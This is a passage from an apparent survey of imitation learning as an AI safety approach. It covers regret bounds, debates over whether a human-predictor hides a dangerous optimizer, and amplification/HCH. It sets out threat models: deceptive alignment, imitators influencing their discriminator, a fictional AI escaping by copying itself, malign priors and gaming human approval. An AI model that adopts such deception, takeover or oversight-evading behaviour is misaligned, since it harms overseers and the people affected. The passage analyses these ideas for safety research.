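Most learning theory guarantees only that the average loss per step goes to zero. A system that made 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million steps would average one per thousand steps, and that average could keep falling even as the system made more fatal mistakes. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

They replace the list of weighted descriptions with the assumption that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is assumed to be at most a constant times the distance between the two situations, and the system does not need to know that constant.

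They proved that, even with this assumption, a system in general has to keep asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the mentor could certainly avoid catastrophe. They avoided this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and gave an algorithm for such classes whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero.

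How simple a rule must be to be learnable depends on how adversarial the environment is. Suppose the mentor telephones every donor whose past gifts exceed some cut-off and writes to the others. If an adversary can choose each donor after watching the system, even this rule is too hard to learn in the standard theory, because the adversary can keep choosing donors closer and closer to the cut-off. The rule becomes learnable if donors arrive randomly enough that no narrow range of past gifts is too common.

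Plaut and colleagues avoid the difficult calculations needed to weigh every possible description, and their class of policies can be too large to list. But they assume a mentor who always takes the same action in the same situation, while the 2021 theorem allows the human's actions to vary. Both results require the human's policy to be in a set that the developers specify in advance, the condition Taylor had already found unrealistic.

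Work on robots has produced weaker but easier-to-use guarantees. *Active Fine-Tuning of Multi-Task Policies* (2024) derives a probabilistic limit on an imitator's error as the number of demonstrations grows, if the policy and its surroundings are smooth enough. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines an "execution guarantee", under which a robot that starts within a certain region achieves the best success rate its policy is capable of. This guarantee can be used to warn users that a robot is outside the conditions it learned in, but it does not require a good policy. A policy that always fails satisfies it from every starting position, because the best success rate it can achieve is zero.

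## Whether a predictor of humans contains a dangerous optimizer

Guarantees such as the 2021 imitation theorem describe a system that predicts what a person would do and has no other aim. Critics of mimicry doubt that training would produce such a system. Their warnings mix three claims that need separate answers:

- The training objective rewards the imitator for its effects on the world, for example on the discriminator that judges it.
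- Accurate prediction of people requires some part of the system to pursue a goal.
- Training may produce a model with a goal of its own, even if neither the objective nor the task requires one.

Developers can change the training so that it no longer rewards the system for affecting the outside world. That would not help if prediction itself requires goal-seeking, or if a goal arises by accident.

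### Gaining by influencing the discriminator

In Christiano's review procedure, Arthur, the imitator, gains when Eva, the discriminator, mistakes its work for the human's. Arthur could gain more by writing better letters or by interfering with Eva. In the forum discussion where he defended imitation, Cohen first wrote that the imitator would have an incentive to take over the world and shut off the discriminator. He then corrected himself, saying that he had treated the imitator as too much of an agent. In existing adversarial training, the discriminator affects the imitator only through gradient updates, the small changes that training makes to the imitator's parameters. The imitator has no belief that the discriminator's verdict depends on the state of the world. Cohen added that the incentive might return with some kinds of discriminator.

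The mathematics of the update supports his correction. Let x be Arthur's output, φ Eva's parameters, and D the probability Eva gives to a human having produced x. Suppose x can also change φ through the outside world, for instance because a letter persuades a technician to replace Eva with a more lenient model. Treating x as a number for simplicity, the full effect of a small change in x is

dD/dx = ∂D/∂x + (∂D/∂φ)(dφ/dx).

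Ordinary adversarial training holds Eva fixed while it adjusts Arthur, so it computes only the first term. Anything Arthur could gain by changing Eva is in the second term. Training can still push Arthur towards outputs that exploit Eva's existing flaws, but not towards writing to the technician.

Reinforcement learning does not separate the two terms. Developers often use it for text because words are discrete, so ∂D/∂x is not directly available. It makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, regardless of why they were rewarded. If a letter went out before Eva judged it, and the technician replaced Eva in the meantime, training would reinforce the letter. Chi and colleagues' model exploited a frozen discriminator only through its answers, without changing anything outside the training process.

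Christiano's procedure blocks the most direct route because the system holds back Arthur's reply until Eva has judged it. Letters that went out unreviewed could still affect later reviews. If each verdict counts only towards the reply under review, training gives Arthur no credit for an earlier letter that weakened Eva, but that letter gets part of the credit if training adds up rewards over many months.

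Retrodiction gives an imitator the least to gain from influencing the human, because the human's answer already exists when training begins and no output can make it easier to predict. This changes if developers keep collecting data while the imitator is in use. Suppose the fundraiser works from drafts written by her copy, and developers retrain the copy every night on the letters she wrote that day. Drafts full of stock phrases would make her letters more predictable. A single update does not reward this, because it treats her letters as fixed. But if the developers run 20 versions with 20 fundraisers and keep the one with the best score, they may select the version that has made its fundraiser most predictable.

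Krueger raised this possibility in the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. He saw some truth in the intuition that supervised learning is safe because it has no built-in incentive to influence the world. But he thought this intuition could create false confidence, since safety also depends on the task, any outer loop of optimization and how developers choose between models. Bengio and colleagues require that a model's deployed outputs never generate its training signal, which would rule out the fundraiser example.

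### Whether prediction requires a goal

Removing the reward for outside effects doesn't settle what happens inside the predictor. In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter collected six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction, restated them as numbered premises and replied to each. Two of the arguments come from Yudkowsky and concern what prediction requires.

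The older one goes back to Yudkowsky's (2008) *Dreams of Friendliness*, a post about "oracles", superintelligent systems that only answer questions. People often told him that an oracle would need no goals. He replied that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn, choose efficient ways to solve problems and improve its own code. He did not say that a safe oracle was impossible, only that building one was a large and difficult problem. Applied to an imitator, the argument runs:

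1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realise this and act on it.

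Cohen and Hutter object mainly to the last two steps. Control over humanity helps most with long-term goals, and an accurate prediction is a short-term one. They also argue that the attention-directing part, which they call a subagent, could model the effects of its choices in two ways. It could model them as affecting only the computation it belongs to, which ends when the prediction comes out, or as changing the state of a particular computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the planet. Both models fit everything the subagent has observed, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation ended. The first model is much simpler, so the subagent will probably use it and have no reason to consider controlling anybody.

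Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model needs more than the detailed model of Earth a predictor of humans already requires, even though Earth contains the computer. A model for choosing between actions has to give a result for actions the subagent does not take, while a description of Earth includes only the actions it does take. The wide model therefore needs an additional rule connecting each possible choice to the state of that particular computer, and physics alone does not supply this rule.

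This reply works well for a system that receives a question, computes and answers, but less well for one that can search the web or send messages before it makes its prediction. The pages and answers that come back are visible effects of the system's choices before the computation ends, so the wide model helps to explain what the subagent observes. The imitator in Taylor and colleagues' example, which performs brain surgery to improve its forecast, has the same freedom to gather information. Restricting it to a fixed record removes that freedom.

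Yudkowsky's later argument, from January 2023, is that if a system can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means, then the ability to reason that way is "somewhere inside" it. In Cohen and Hutter's version, this reasoning subroutine then finds that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and does so.

They reply first that the argument confuses human reasoning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, with reasoning that would use every available resource. Predicting people requires only the human kind. More fundamentally, a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator's subroutine works out how a person with an email account and access to a bank account could get computers manufactured. It returns a list of keystrokes, but nobody has sent the emails or moved the money. The plan could take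 effect by itself only if the subroutine were given a problem in which the available actions were writing values to its own place in the computer's memory, and imitating a person who is planning never requires solving that problem.

When the imitator is in use, its output affects the world, but the imitator produces that output as a prediction of what the person would do. As with Christiano's predictor that uses a planning algorithm, the danger depends on how accurately the imitator copies the person, not on whether it contains a planner.

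Yudkowsky has also compared a predictor to an actress. An actress who plays a drunk convincingly is not drunk, and her roles reveal little about what she wants. A system that can play thousands of people might likewise work differently from all of them. One reply is that the actress had wants before she took up acting, whereas only prediction has shaped the network. *Dreams of Friendliness* contains an answer to this, which is that natural selection shaped humans only for replication, yet they ended up with drives of their own. The parallel is imperfect, because selection acted on whole lives, in which a lasting desire for food or status could help for decades, while training a predictor scores one answer at a time. This makes lasting goals less useful to a predictor than they were to our ancestors, but it doesn't show that none would arise.

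### Learning to plan without human limits

Training might give a predictor a goal even if prediction doesn't require one. Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because human decisions come partly from planning, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn to plan, but probably not exactly as humans do. For example, a person may plan only so far ahead, or stop caring about further gains beyond some point, and the model may learn to plan without those limits. Such a planner would probably have reasons to gather resources and resist interference.

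Krueger himself listed several possible answers. Mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless, and developers might be able to restrict the kinds of model they train. He was quite uncertain about how much the issue mattered.

Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to ensure success. A model that describes people as human in most situations and optimal in a few is more complicated than one that describes them as human throughout.

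Data can quickly rule out the wrong planner. Suppose that, for each letter, a description of the fundraiser as an unlimited planner gives her actual words 10 per cent less probability than the correct description does. After 100 letters, its weight relative to the correct description has fallen by a factor of about 38,000. But if the two descriptions make the same predictions in every situation the data cover, their relative weight never changes. If the fundraiser has never had the chance to control a bank, the data can't show her declining to do so, and the predictor has to infer from her other behaviour whether she would decline.

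Cohen made the argument from data in the forum discussion, and Krueger called it very good but was unsure how decisive it was. Krueger was thinking of neural networks, which don't compare every hypothesis as an ideal predictor would. He pictured a network learning through sudden insights. It might discover planning first and only later learn the limits and habits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. That period matters only if the network can act during it, so it would cause no harm if developers trained on a fixed record and released nothing until training was complete. Even then, the finished network could lack limits that the data never reveal.

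Cohen wrote that the point of imitating humans is to produce a weak, conservative and lazy optimizer, because humans are like that, so the mere presence of an inner optimizer did not worry him. Another participant guessed a roughly 40 per cent chance that simple approaches to imitation would produce something like an inner optimizer. On Cohen's view, even a much higher probability would not show that the optimizer was dangerous, because the danger depends on how it differs from a person.

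In the comments on Krueger's post, one reader argued that the discriminator could guard against a dangerous imitator. If the human could seize control of the AI laboratory but never does, even a fairly simple discriminator should recognise that a system reaching for weapons is not the human. For subtler plans, the reader suggested letting the discriminator inspect the imitator's internal states. The reader assumed that recognising a malicious plan should be no harder than inventing one, so a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator should manage it. Krueger answered that he did not expect developers working to a deadline to have anything close to an ideal discriminator. The MIRI agenda's examples of plagiarism and hidden messages also count against the reader's assumption, because they show that some faults are much easier to produce than to find. Access to internal states would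 help the discriminator find some of these faults, if it could interpret those states.

### Playing a character who takes over the world

Gwern Branwen's (2022) *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is a short story about HQU, a system whose developers use evolutionary search to improve its rewards across many tasks and also train it to predict text. During training, HQU processes an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns against people. Because Clippy's circumstances match its own, HQU assigns a probability of about 0.001 per cent to being Clippy. It also predicts that Clippy's victory would bring an enormous reward, so its choices begin to shift towards what Clippy would do, and it treats this shift as further evidence that it is Clippy. When the probability reaches about 0.1 per cent and is rising fast, HQU breaks into another computer and copies itself there.

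Cohen and Hutter turn the story into an argument about pure imitators:

1. An imitator of human text comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues the story as it expects the story to go.
3. In the story, the AI takes control of humanity and causes its extinction, so the imitator does the same.

They note that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Against the first premise, they argue that people on Earth produced the training data, so "humans wrote this" explains it better than "a superintelligence did this". Somebody could still deliberately prompt the imitator with such a story, but it would then predict what a human author would write next. Human authors don't know how to take over the real world. They can describe a strategy that succeeds in fiction, but it would fail if someone connected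 the character's actions to the internet.

The original story depends heavily on reward, which a pure imitator lacks. HQU turns towards Clippy because Clippy's future would bring a high reward, and without that reward HQU would have no reason to prefer this character to any other. The reply about human authors makes extinction unlikely, though, without ruling out lesser harms. Many writers know how fraud works, and an imitator playing a fraudster with access to a real bank account could commit fraud.

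### Predicting well in order to act later

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own but behaves as its developers want during training, so that it can pursue that goal later. According to Cohen and Hutter, the examples in the paper concern reinforcement learning, although Hubinger regards the argument as applying to machine learning generally. For an imitator, the argument runs:

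1. One network that fits the data simulates the person and outputs the result.
2. Another network contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent believes that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
3. During training, the subagent makes the network imitate well, so that training leaves its parameters alone.
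4. After training, it uses its position to take control and achieve its goal.
5. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so training might produce the second.

Hubinger and colleagues said only that this might happen, not that training was more likely to find the second network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a similar account for predictors. Some final goals may have very simple descriptions, and predicting well may help achieve them as long as errors are penalised. A network that favours simple solutions could learn such a goal, predict accurately throughout training, and stop doing so when it expects no further penalty.

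Cohen and Hutter's first objection concerns the subagent's beliefs. Training shapes the subagent only according to how well it helps the network predict the current answer. Predicting that answer doesn't require the subagent to believe that its surroundings will continue after the next update, or to identify itself with a particular set of parameters. Planning programs already work without any concept of what they are. The argument therefore depends on an unexplained assumption that the subagent has the beliefs it would need to care about the survival of "its" parameters.

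A predictor of human text will learn a great deal about how people train neural networks, which is a difficulty for this objection. Cohen and Hutter can reply that knowing a fact is different from using it to choose actions. That distinction is clear in a program with separate components for knowledge and planning, but may be less clear in a large network where the same parameters do both.

Their second objection is that the subagent could not protect itself. Some component of the network has to work out what the human would do, and during training the subagent only approves that component's answer. "A rock could do that," they write. They therefore expect training to replace the subagent with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use.

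How strong this pressure is depends on the network's design. Suppose the subagent controls a gate, so that the network's probability for the human's answer is

p = g · p_imitator + (1 − g) · p_other,

where g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z is the signal from the subagent. The rate at which g responds to a small change in z is g(1 − g). When z is 0, this is 0.25. When z is 10, the gate is almost fully open and the rate is about 0.000045, more than 5,000 times smaller. A subagent that always approves firmly would therefore receive very little correction through the gate. Its parameters could still drift, or lose their function because training needs them for something else, but the gate itself gives training little reason to remove them.

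Cohen and Hutter say that their objection is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the architecture. If the subagent and the imitating component share parameters, they expect training to favour imitation. They compare this to a network that can name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If it is then trained only on pictures, its ability to name artists will fade. The comparison supports the idea that an unused skill decays, but a deceptive subagent would constantly use part of its skill to decide whether training was still going on.

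### Hostile reasoners in an ideal predictor

Christiano's argument, from November 2016, is the strangest of the six and concerns the most idealised kind of predictor. A universal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its data. It gives a program of length L bits an initial weight of about 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight, and discards programs that make wrong predictions. The argument is that some of the programs that remain may contain intelligent beings who want to mislead the predictor:

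1. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a restatement by Mark Xu, stresses that laws which give rise to beings with preferences need only a very simple program.
2. A civilisation in such a universe may suspect that its world is a hypothesis in somebody else's predictor, and that the program reads its output from some part of that world.
3. The civilisation works out which predictions are important elsewhere, picks some at random, and writes the matching data wherever the program might be reading.
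4. If it happens to match our data, the program has predicted correctly and keeps its weight.
5. At an important moment, the civilisation writes something else, chosen to cause the construction of an AI that serves its interests.

The honest explanation of a record of human behaviour is a program that needs the laws of our universe and a rule for finding and reading that record, which might be magnetised spots on a hard disk on a moving planet. Christiano argued that a civilisation could put its message in places that are far easier to describe. In the comments on Cohen's (2021) *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, he retold the argument as a story in which the civilisation encodes its message in clumps of matter the size of stars, or in physics experiments at unprecedented energies. It could limit the resources it used by making the attempt with a probability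 of only 1 per cent, which would make the hypothesis about 7 bits longer.

Cohen replied that the civilisation could not know where the program reads its output, because the reading leaves no trace in the civilisation's world. He imagined a program with 80 output instructions, each one of three possible kinds. That gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence would not help the civilisation guess. Christiano answered that the civilisation could ignore most of the possible rules for where output is read, since nobody could control them, and write to many of the remaining places at once.

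Cohen and Hutter later put more weight on a different objection. If the civilisation picks our data from some range of important and exploitable worlds, a program could sample from that range directly and leave the civilisation out. They think this direct program is much simpler, and that if it were not, we ought to believe that such a civilisation is feeding us our experiences.

The dispute is mainly about whether the direct program is shorter. Let a be the number of bits needed to define "important and exploitable worlds" directly, and b the number needed to specify a universe whose inhabitants would work out the definition and act on it. The hostile program then has 2^(a−b) times the weight of the direct one. A difference of 20 bits in either direction changes the ratio by a factor of about a million, and nobody has calculated either number. Cohen and Hutter's intuition that b is larger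 seems reasonable, because the inhabitants must also decide to devote resources to a scheme whose success they can never observe. But simple laws can have very complicated consequences, so it is not absurd to think that b is smaller.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a post by a former sceptic, takes a position between the two. A universal predictor does not model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it assigns a low probability to its data coming from a decision-maker's sensors rather than, for instance, the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which a civilisation cares only about influencing decision-makers would explain the source of the data with little added complexity. The post concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but depends on many conditions. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life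 fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care strongly about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also becomes less probable each time an important moment passes without interference. The post's best guess is that the universal predictor is probably not dangerous "in practice".

The argument applies even less directly to systems that people can build. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* points out that no program can compute a universal predictor, so beings inside a program could not run one to learn its predictions. A commenter on the 2025 post adds that a limit on running time would usually exclude hypotheses that simulate a whole universe, because they take so much computation. A neural network that answers in seconds does too little computation to simulate a civilisation. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks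 it possible but unlikely that his argument is correct for the advanced systems people will end up building.

### How much safety accurate imitation provides

The replies to the six arguments support Cohen and Hutter's more general claim that training an imitator aims powerful optimization at a safe target, because a system indistinguishable from humans would not wipe them out. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction should show, step by step, how such training would miss its target. This is a fair demand, but it does not prove that training will succeed. The weakest premise is that an advanced imitator will imitate well, since a system can do so on average and still fail in one rare situation that matters.

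The "twins" in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues show how this could happen. They copy the person until an unprecedented event and then pursue a high score. Suppose the imitator assigns the twins a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, when the event happens. If the imitator samples from its predictions, it will act like a twin about once in a trillion such occasions. If developers instead train an agent to maximize the score and allow it to diverge from the imitator by 40 bits, or about 28 nats, the agent can act like a twin every time.

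The same hypothesis is therefore almost harmless in a pure imitator but potentially dangerous in an agent built on top of it. This fits Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation is probably safe and long-term planning agents are not. The 40-bit figure is only an illustration. Nobody knows how much weight a real network gives to such hypotheses, and neural networks may not favour the same explanations as an ideal predictor.

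Cohen and colleagues' silent-teacher experiment supports the claim that maximization can bring out rare behaviour already present in a predictor. It provides little evidence about whether the predictor contains a hidden goal, because producing an empty message requires no planning.

A better experiment would give a pure text predictor realistic opportunities to deceive people or gain power, then repeat the test on the same model after reinforcement learning. If the predictor took those opportunities more often than the people it had learned from, that would be strong evidence against Cohen and Hutter's view. If the model did so only after reinforcement learning, that would support the distinction they draw. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would still be hard to detect.

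Pure imitation may also be hard to maintain. A person who works on a project for months keeps learning, and a useful copy would have to do the same. Developers could retrain the copy on what the person does next, but if the work is new, there may be no record of a person doing it. An obvious alternative is reinforcement learning, which would again reward the system for its effects on the world. An argument that pure imitators are safe would then apply only to the system before this further training.

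This complicates Cohen and Hutter's advice that regulators restrict long-term planning agents without heavily burdening imitators. The distinction is useful if developers leave an imitator as it is. But as Cohen and colleagues observe, leading language models combine a purely predictive model with reinforcement learning, so a regulator would have to examine how far the reinforcement learning has moved the model from the original imitator.

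## Imitating a human who has AI assistants

Developers add reinforcement learning to an imitator partly because an AI that only imitates a person has that person's limits. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano proposed changing the demonstrator instead. The AI would imitate a human who is helped by AI assistants from earlier rounds of the same training. He called this bootstrapping and thought it could in principle take AI well past human level.

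The loop runs as follows:

1. A person answers questions unaided, and a model, M₁, learns to copy the answers.
2. The person answers harder questions, with several copies of M₁ to consult.
3. A new model, M₂, learns to give the answers that the person and the assistants reached together.
4. Copies of M₂ replace the old assistants, and the person moves on to still harder questions.

Step 2 is now called amplification and step 3 distillation. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification means repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

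The assistants need a wider range of skills than the final task requires. Someone demonstrating chess might want help evaluating moves and identifying key considerations, so the demonstrations have to cover those tasks too. Christiano also saw that in some domains the person would contribute nothing. If the assistants evaluate moves and the person mechanically picks the best one, the scheme amounts to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with "a gratuitous human in the loop". In a convincing demonstration of the scheme, the person would have to contribute enough to justify their time.

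The safety argument is an induction that starts from a trustworthy person working alone. If a trustworthy person with safe assistants makes a safe team, and if copying a safe team produces a safe model, then every later model is safe too. Critics dispute both conditions.

### One question through two levels

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a charity run or a gala dinner would raise more money after costs. The fundraiser has an hour and can ask AI assistants questions. Each assistant answers as the fundraiser would if she had an hour and assistants of her own.

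- The fundraiser asks one assistant how much the run would raise after costs, and another the same about the dinner.
- The assistant working on the run asks how many people would enter, how much each would bring in and what the event would cost. The answers are 800, £60 and £13,000, so it reports £35,000.
- The assistant working on the dinner asks the same three questions and hears 200 guests, £250 each and £22,000 in costs. It reports £28,000.
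- The fundraiser recommends the run, which would raise £7,000 more.

This takes nine hours of work: one for the fundraiser, two for the assistants she consults, and six for the assistants they consult in turn. Nobody has to consider more than three answers at once. In training, M₁ would learn to answer the six simple questions, M₂ to estimate what a single event would raise, and M₃ to compare the two events. The real fundraiser only breaks up one question and combines the answers. She might prefer the dinner after all, because guests often become regular donors, and the copy would learn that judgement along with the arithmetic.

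### HCH, the ideal limit

If every assistant can always consult further assistants, the tree has no bottom. Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a text he first published on 29 January 2016, named this ideal HCH. The letters stand for the title, a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. Let H(Q; f) be the answer a human gives to question Q when they can put questions to f. HCH is then a question-answerer that satisfies

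HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH) for every Q.

Christiano thought this was the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he added that it had plenty of problems.

One problem is that the equation defining HCH may have many solutions. If the human passes every question on unchanged, no one in the tree ever works on it, and almost any answer is consistent with the definition. A commenter imagined a worse case, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is unique only if the chain of questions always ends, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

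The same commenter asked what a finite tree could do if each person had one day and ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, if people could also pass each other pointers to earlier work. The commenter doubted this, because a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Distillation would make a tree of this size practical. If every copy were perfect, each round of training would add a level to the tree, while the real person would work only at the top.

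Real training can only approximate HCH. Christiano defined one version in which an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting it. In another version, a reinforcement learner maximizes the evaluation it receives from a human who has consulted it. He suspected that the reinforcement learning version could be as capable as its underlying algorithm but that the predictive version probably could not. He also expected that a more cautious human would make the system less capable but more likely to serve that human's interests.

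### From ALBA to iterated distillation and amplification

ALBA, a more detailed proposal that Christiano made in 2016, used the same loop but trained the next agent on a reward function supplied by the assisted human, instead of training it to copy that human. That October, Christiano defined capability amplification as a separate problem: using a policy A to carry out a better policy, A⁺, using far more resources. In his example, A cannot answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but it can report that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks A for those two figures can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble.

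Christiano allowed A⁺ to take a day when A takes a second, so the process could call A up to 86,400 times in sequence. A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies that developers can run efficiently leads from A to C, with each policy no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction divides the policies that developers can run efficiently into a weaker set and a stronger set, such that amplifying a member of the weaker set never yields anything as good as a member of the stronger set. This division resembles the partition that blocks training in meeting halfway.

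The most serious obstacle seemed to be ideas too complicated for any one participant to understand. Suppose the people in the tree have never encountered calculus, each works for one day, and together they have to write a good textbook on general relativity. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread over many people, who must write correct sentences about a theory none of them understands. Christiano called this a hard problem, and at the time he considered capability amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

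Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* argues that analysing amplification requires a model of humans as agents with limited computing power, and that no model of agents at the time explained why a scheme like HCH would work. The induction therefore has no proof comparable to the theorems about imitating a single human.

By 2018 people usually called the loop iterated distillation and amplification, a name that doesn't specify how the distillation works. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the aim was to build arbitrarily powerful assistants that can compete with unaligned AI and only try to help their operators.

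### Copying the team or seeking its approval

An imitative distillation step trains the new model to give the answer the assisted human would give. The alternative is to train it on the human's approval. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an agent called Arthur proposes an action, and a human overseer called Hugh rates it after consulting another instance of Arthur. Hugh oversees that instance in the same way. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can judge a slightly smarter agent, and that agent can then help judge the next one.

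The two methods aim at different end points. Let r(Q, a; M) be the rating that a human with access to M gives to answer a. If training succeeds perfectly, then

imitation: M(Q) = H(Q; M)

approval: M(Q) = the answer a that maximizes r(Q, a; M).

The imitative equation is the definition of HCH. In 2020 Hubinger argued that this is a strong reason to prefer imitation. He called an objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what people want. No real model will score perfectly, but if the optimum is safe, further training moves the model towards something safe. The optimum for imitation is a tree of humans, which people can at least reason about, while the optimum for approval is a tree of humans interspersed with maximizers, each searching for the answer that the human above it would rate highest. Hubinger thought it extremely likely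 that such a system could game human approval, and said that nobody knows what perfect approval-based amplification looks like.

The optimum is HCH only if the training data keep expanding to cover the new questions that each round makes possible. One reader pointed out that a model could hack the operating system and still earn a perfect score by outputting exactly what HCH would. Hubinger answered that he would count every channel through which the model affects anything as part of its output. The same assumption is made about a copycat, which is supposed to affect the world only through its output.

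Hubinger considered turning approval into imitation by having people write their own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer was to their own. He was sceptical because the model's answer could still influence their ratings.

William Saunders, who worked on these schemes, replied that imitation might not avoid maximization, because people in the tree may need to run searches. Suppose the fundraiser wants the best slogan. She can divide all the slogans into two halves, ask one assistant for the best in each half, and choose between the two answers. If the assistants do the same, 20 levels are enough to search about a million slogans. The result is the slogan that wins every comparison, so the tree as a whole maximizes approval even though each participant faithfully imitates a person. That slogan may win by exploiting a weakness in human judgement.

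Hubinger answered that people can be told not to do such things. Saunders thought it could take a lot of further alignment work to write instructions that still left the system highly capable. He expected imitation to be safer by default on problems that people can break up without a search, and wanted to use approval only where necessary. Christiano had argued elsewhere that a competitive system needs to search for highly rated actions, so developers have to fix the weaknesses in human judgement whichever method they use.

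Another reader doubted that a tree of humans would behave like any one human. Human society is also made of humans, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Hubinger thought that a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. Someone pointed out in a further comment that competitiveness and alignment are hard to separate, because a tree that refuses everything except simple arithmetic is trivially safe. A claim that HCH is safe is therefore useful only if it also covers what HCH can do.

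### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

Despite such arguments, Christiano and Ought, a research group that studied how to break reasoning into small steps, had turned to approval. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these discussions, explained why, drawing mainly on an email exchange with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger. Christiano mainly worried that the assisted human would eventually become more capable than any model the developers could train. Trying to copy HCH as closely as possible would then give poor results, unless closeness was measured in a rather sophisticated way.

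This is the block-stacking problem, with the team as the human and the new model as the robot. It is harder to avoid here than in the original example, because amplification is supposed to make the demonstrator more capable in every round. A model trained on ratings only has to find the best answer within its own abilities, as the slow robot does, rather than reproduce the team's work.

Dai had suggested that the team could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. The team would raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning well, then step back or try another method. Messikommer and colleagues later did something similar for robots, using penalized teachers. Saunders gave a practical reason for using approval. It made experiments with human participants easier to run, partly because imitation needed large trees.

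### The 2018 experiments

OpenAI tested the imitative loop on five tasks with known answers in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), comparing amplification with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers. The last column gives the number of times training called on the coordinator, which stood in for the human and broke questions into parts.

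| Task | Typical question | Calls to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after repeated identical shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | 24,000 |
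| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |

In the first task, let σ be a shuffle of 64 items, so that σ¹³(x) is the position of item x after 13 shuffles. The coordinator computes this as σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). It asks the model for the result of six shuffles, asks again starting from that result, and looks up the last shuffle. Answering the question about six shuffles requires a model that has learned to answer the one about three, which can be answered without the model's help.

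Training ran four processes in parallel:

1. The coordinator answered questions with the current model's help, and the system recorded every decision it made.
2. A second model learned to predict those decisions, so that training needed the coordinator less often.
3. This second model, working with copies of the main model, answered many more questions.
4. The main model learned to give the resulting answers directly.

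The system therefore learned by imitating both the coordinator and the team. It solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with supervised learning, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification had no correct answers to the full questions and learned from the much smaller number of decompositions in the table. This supports the idea that people can teach a machine how to divide up a task with less effort than they would need to show it the finished work.

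No human took part. A hand-written program acted as coordinator and always divided the problem correctly, and the simplest questions automatically received true answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that involving real people would have introduced complications and that the idea was in its very early stages. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. They also suspected that many important applications would use the team to learn a reward function instead of having the model copy the team's answers.

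The trained model does not keep the tree, and it may solve the problem in a completely different way from the team, because training compares only the answers. This matters for safety even on such simple tasks. The fundraiser can inspect how her assistants compared the run with the dinner, but she cannot assume that M₃'s answer depends on the same considerations.

### Errors that pass from one copy to the next

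In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, written in March 2018, Yudkowsky asked what happens when the copies are imperfect. A D-imitation is a copy of a human that is imperfect to the degree D that the scheme allows. The next round copies a team of D-imitations, again with errors, which gives a DD-imitation. He said he would take a practical interest in the scheme only if, among other conditions, both kinds of imitation robustly preserved the original person's goodness.

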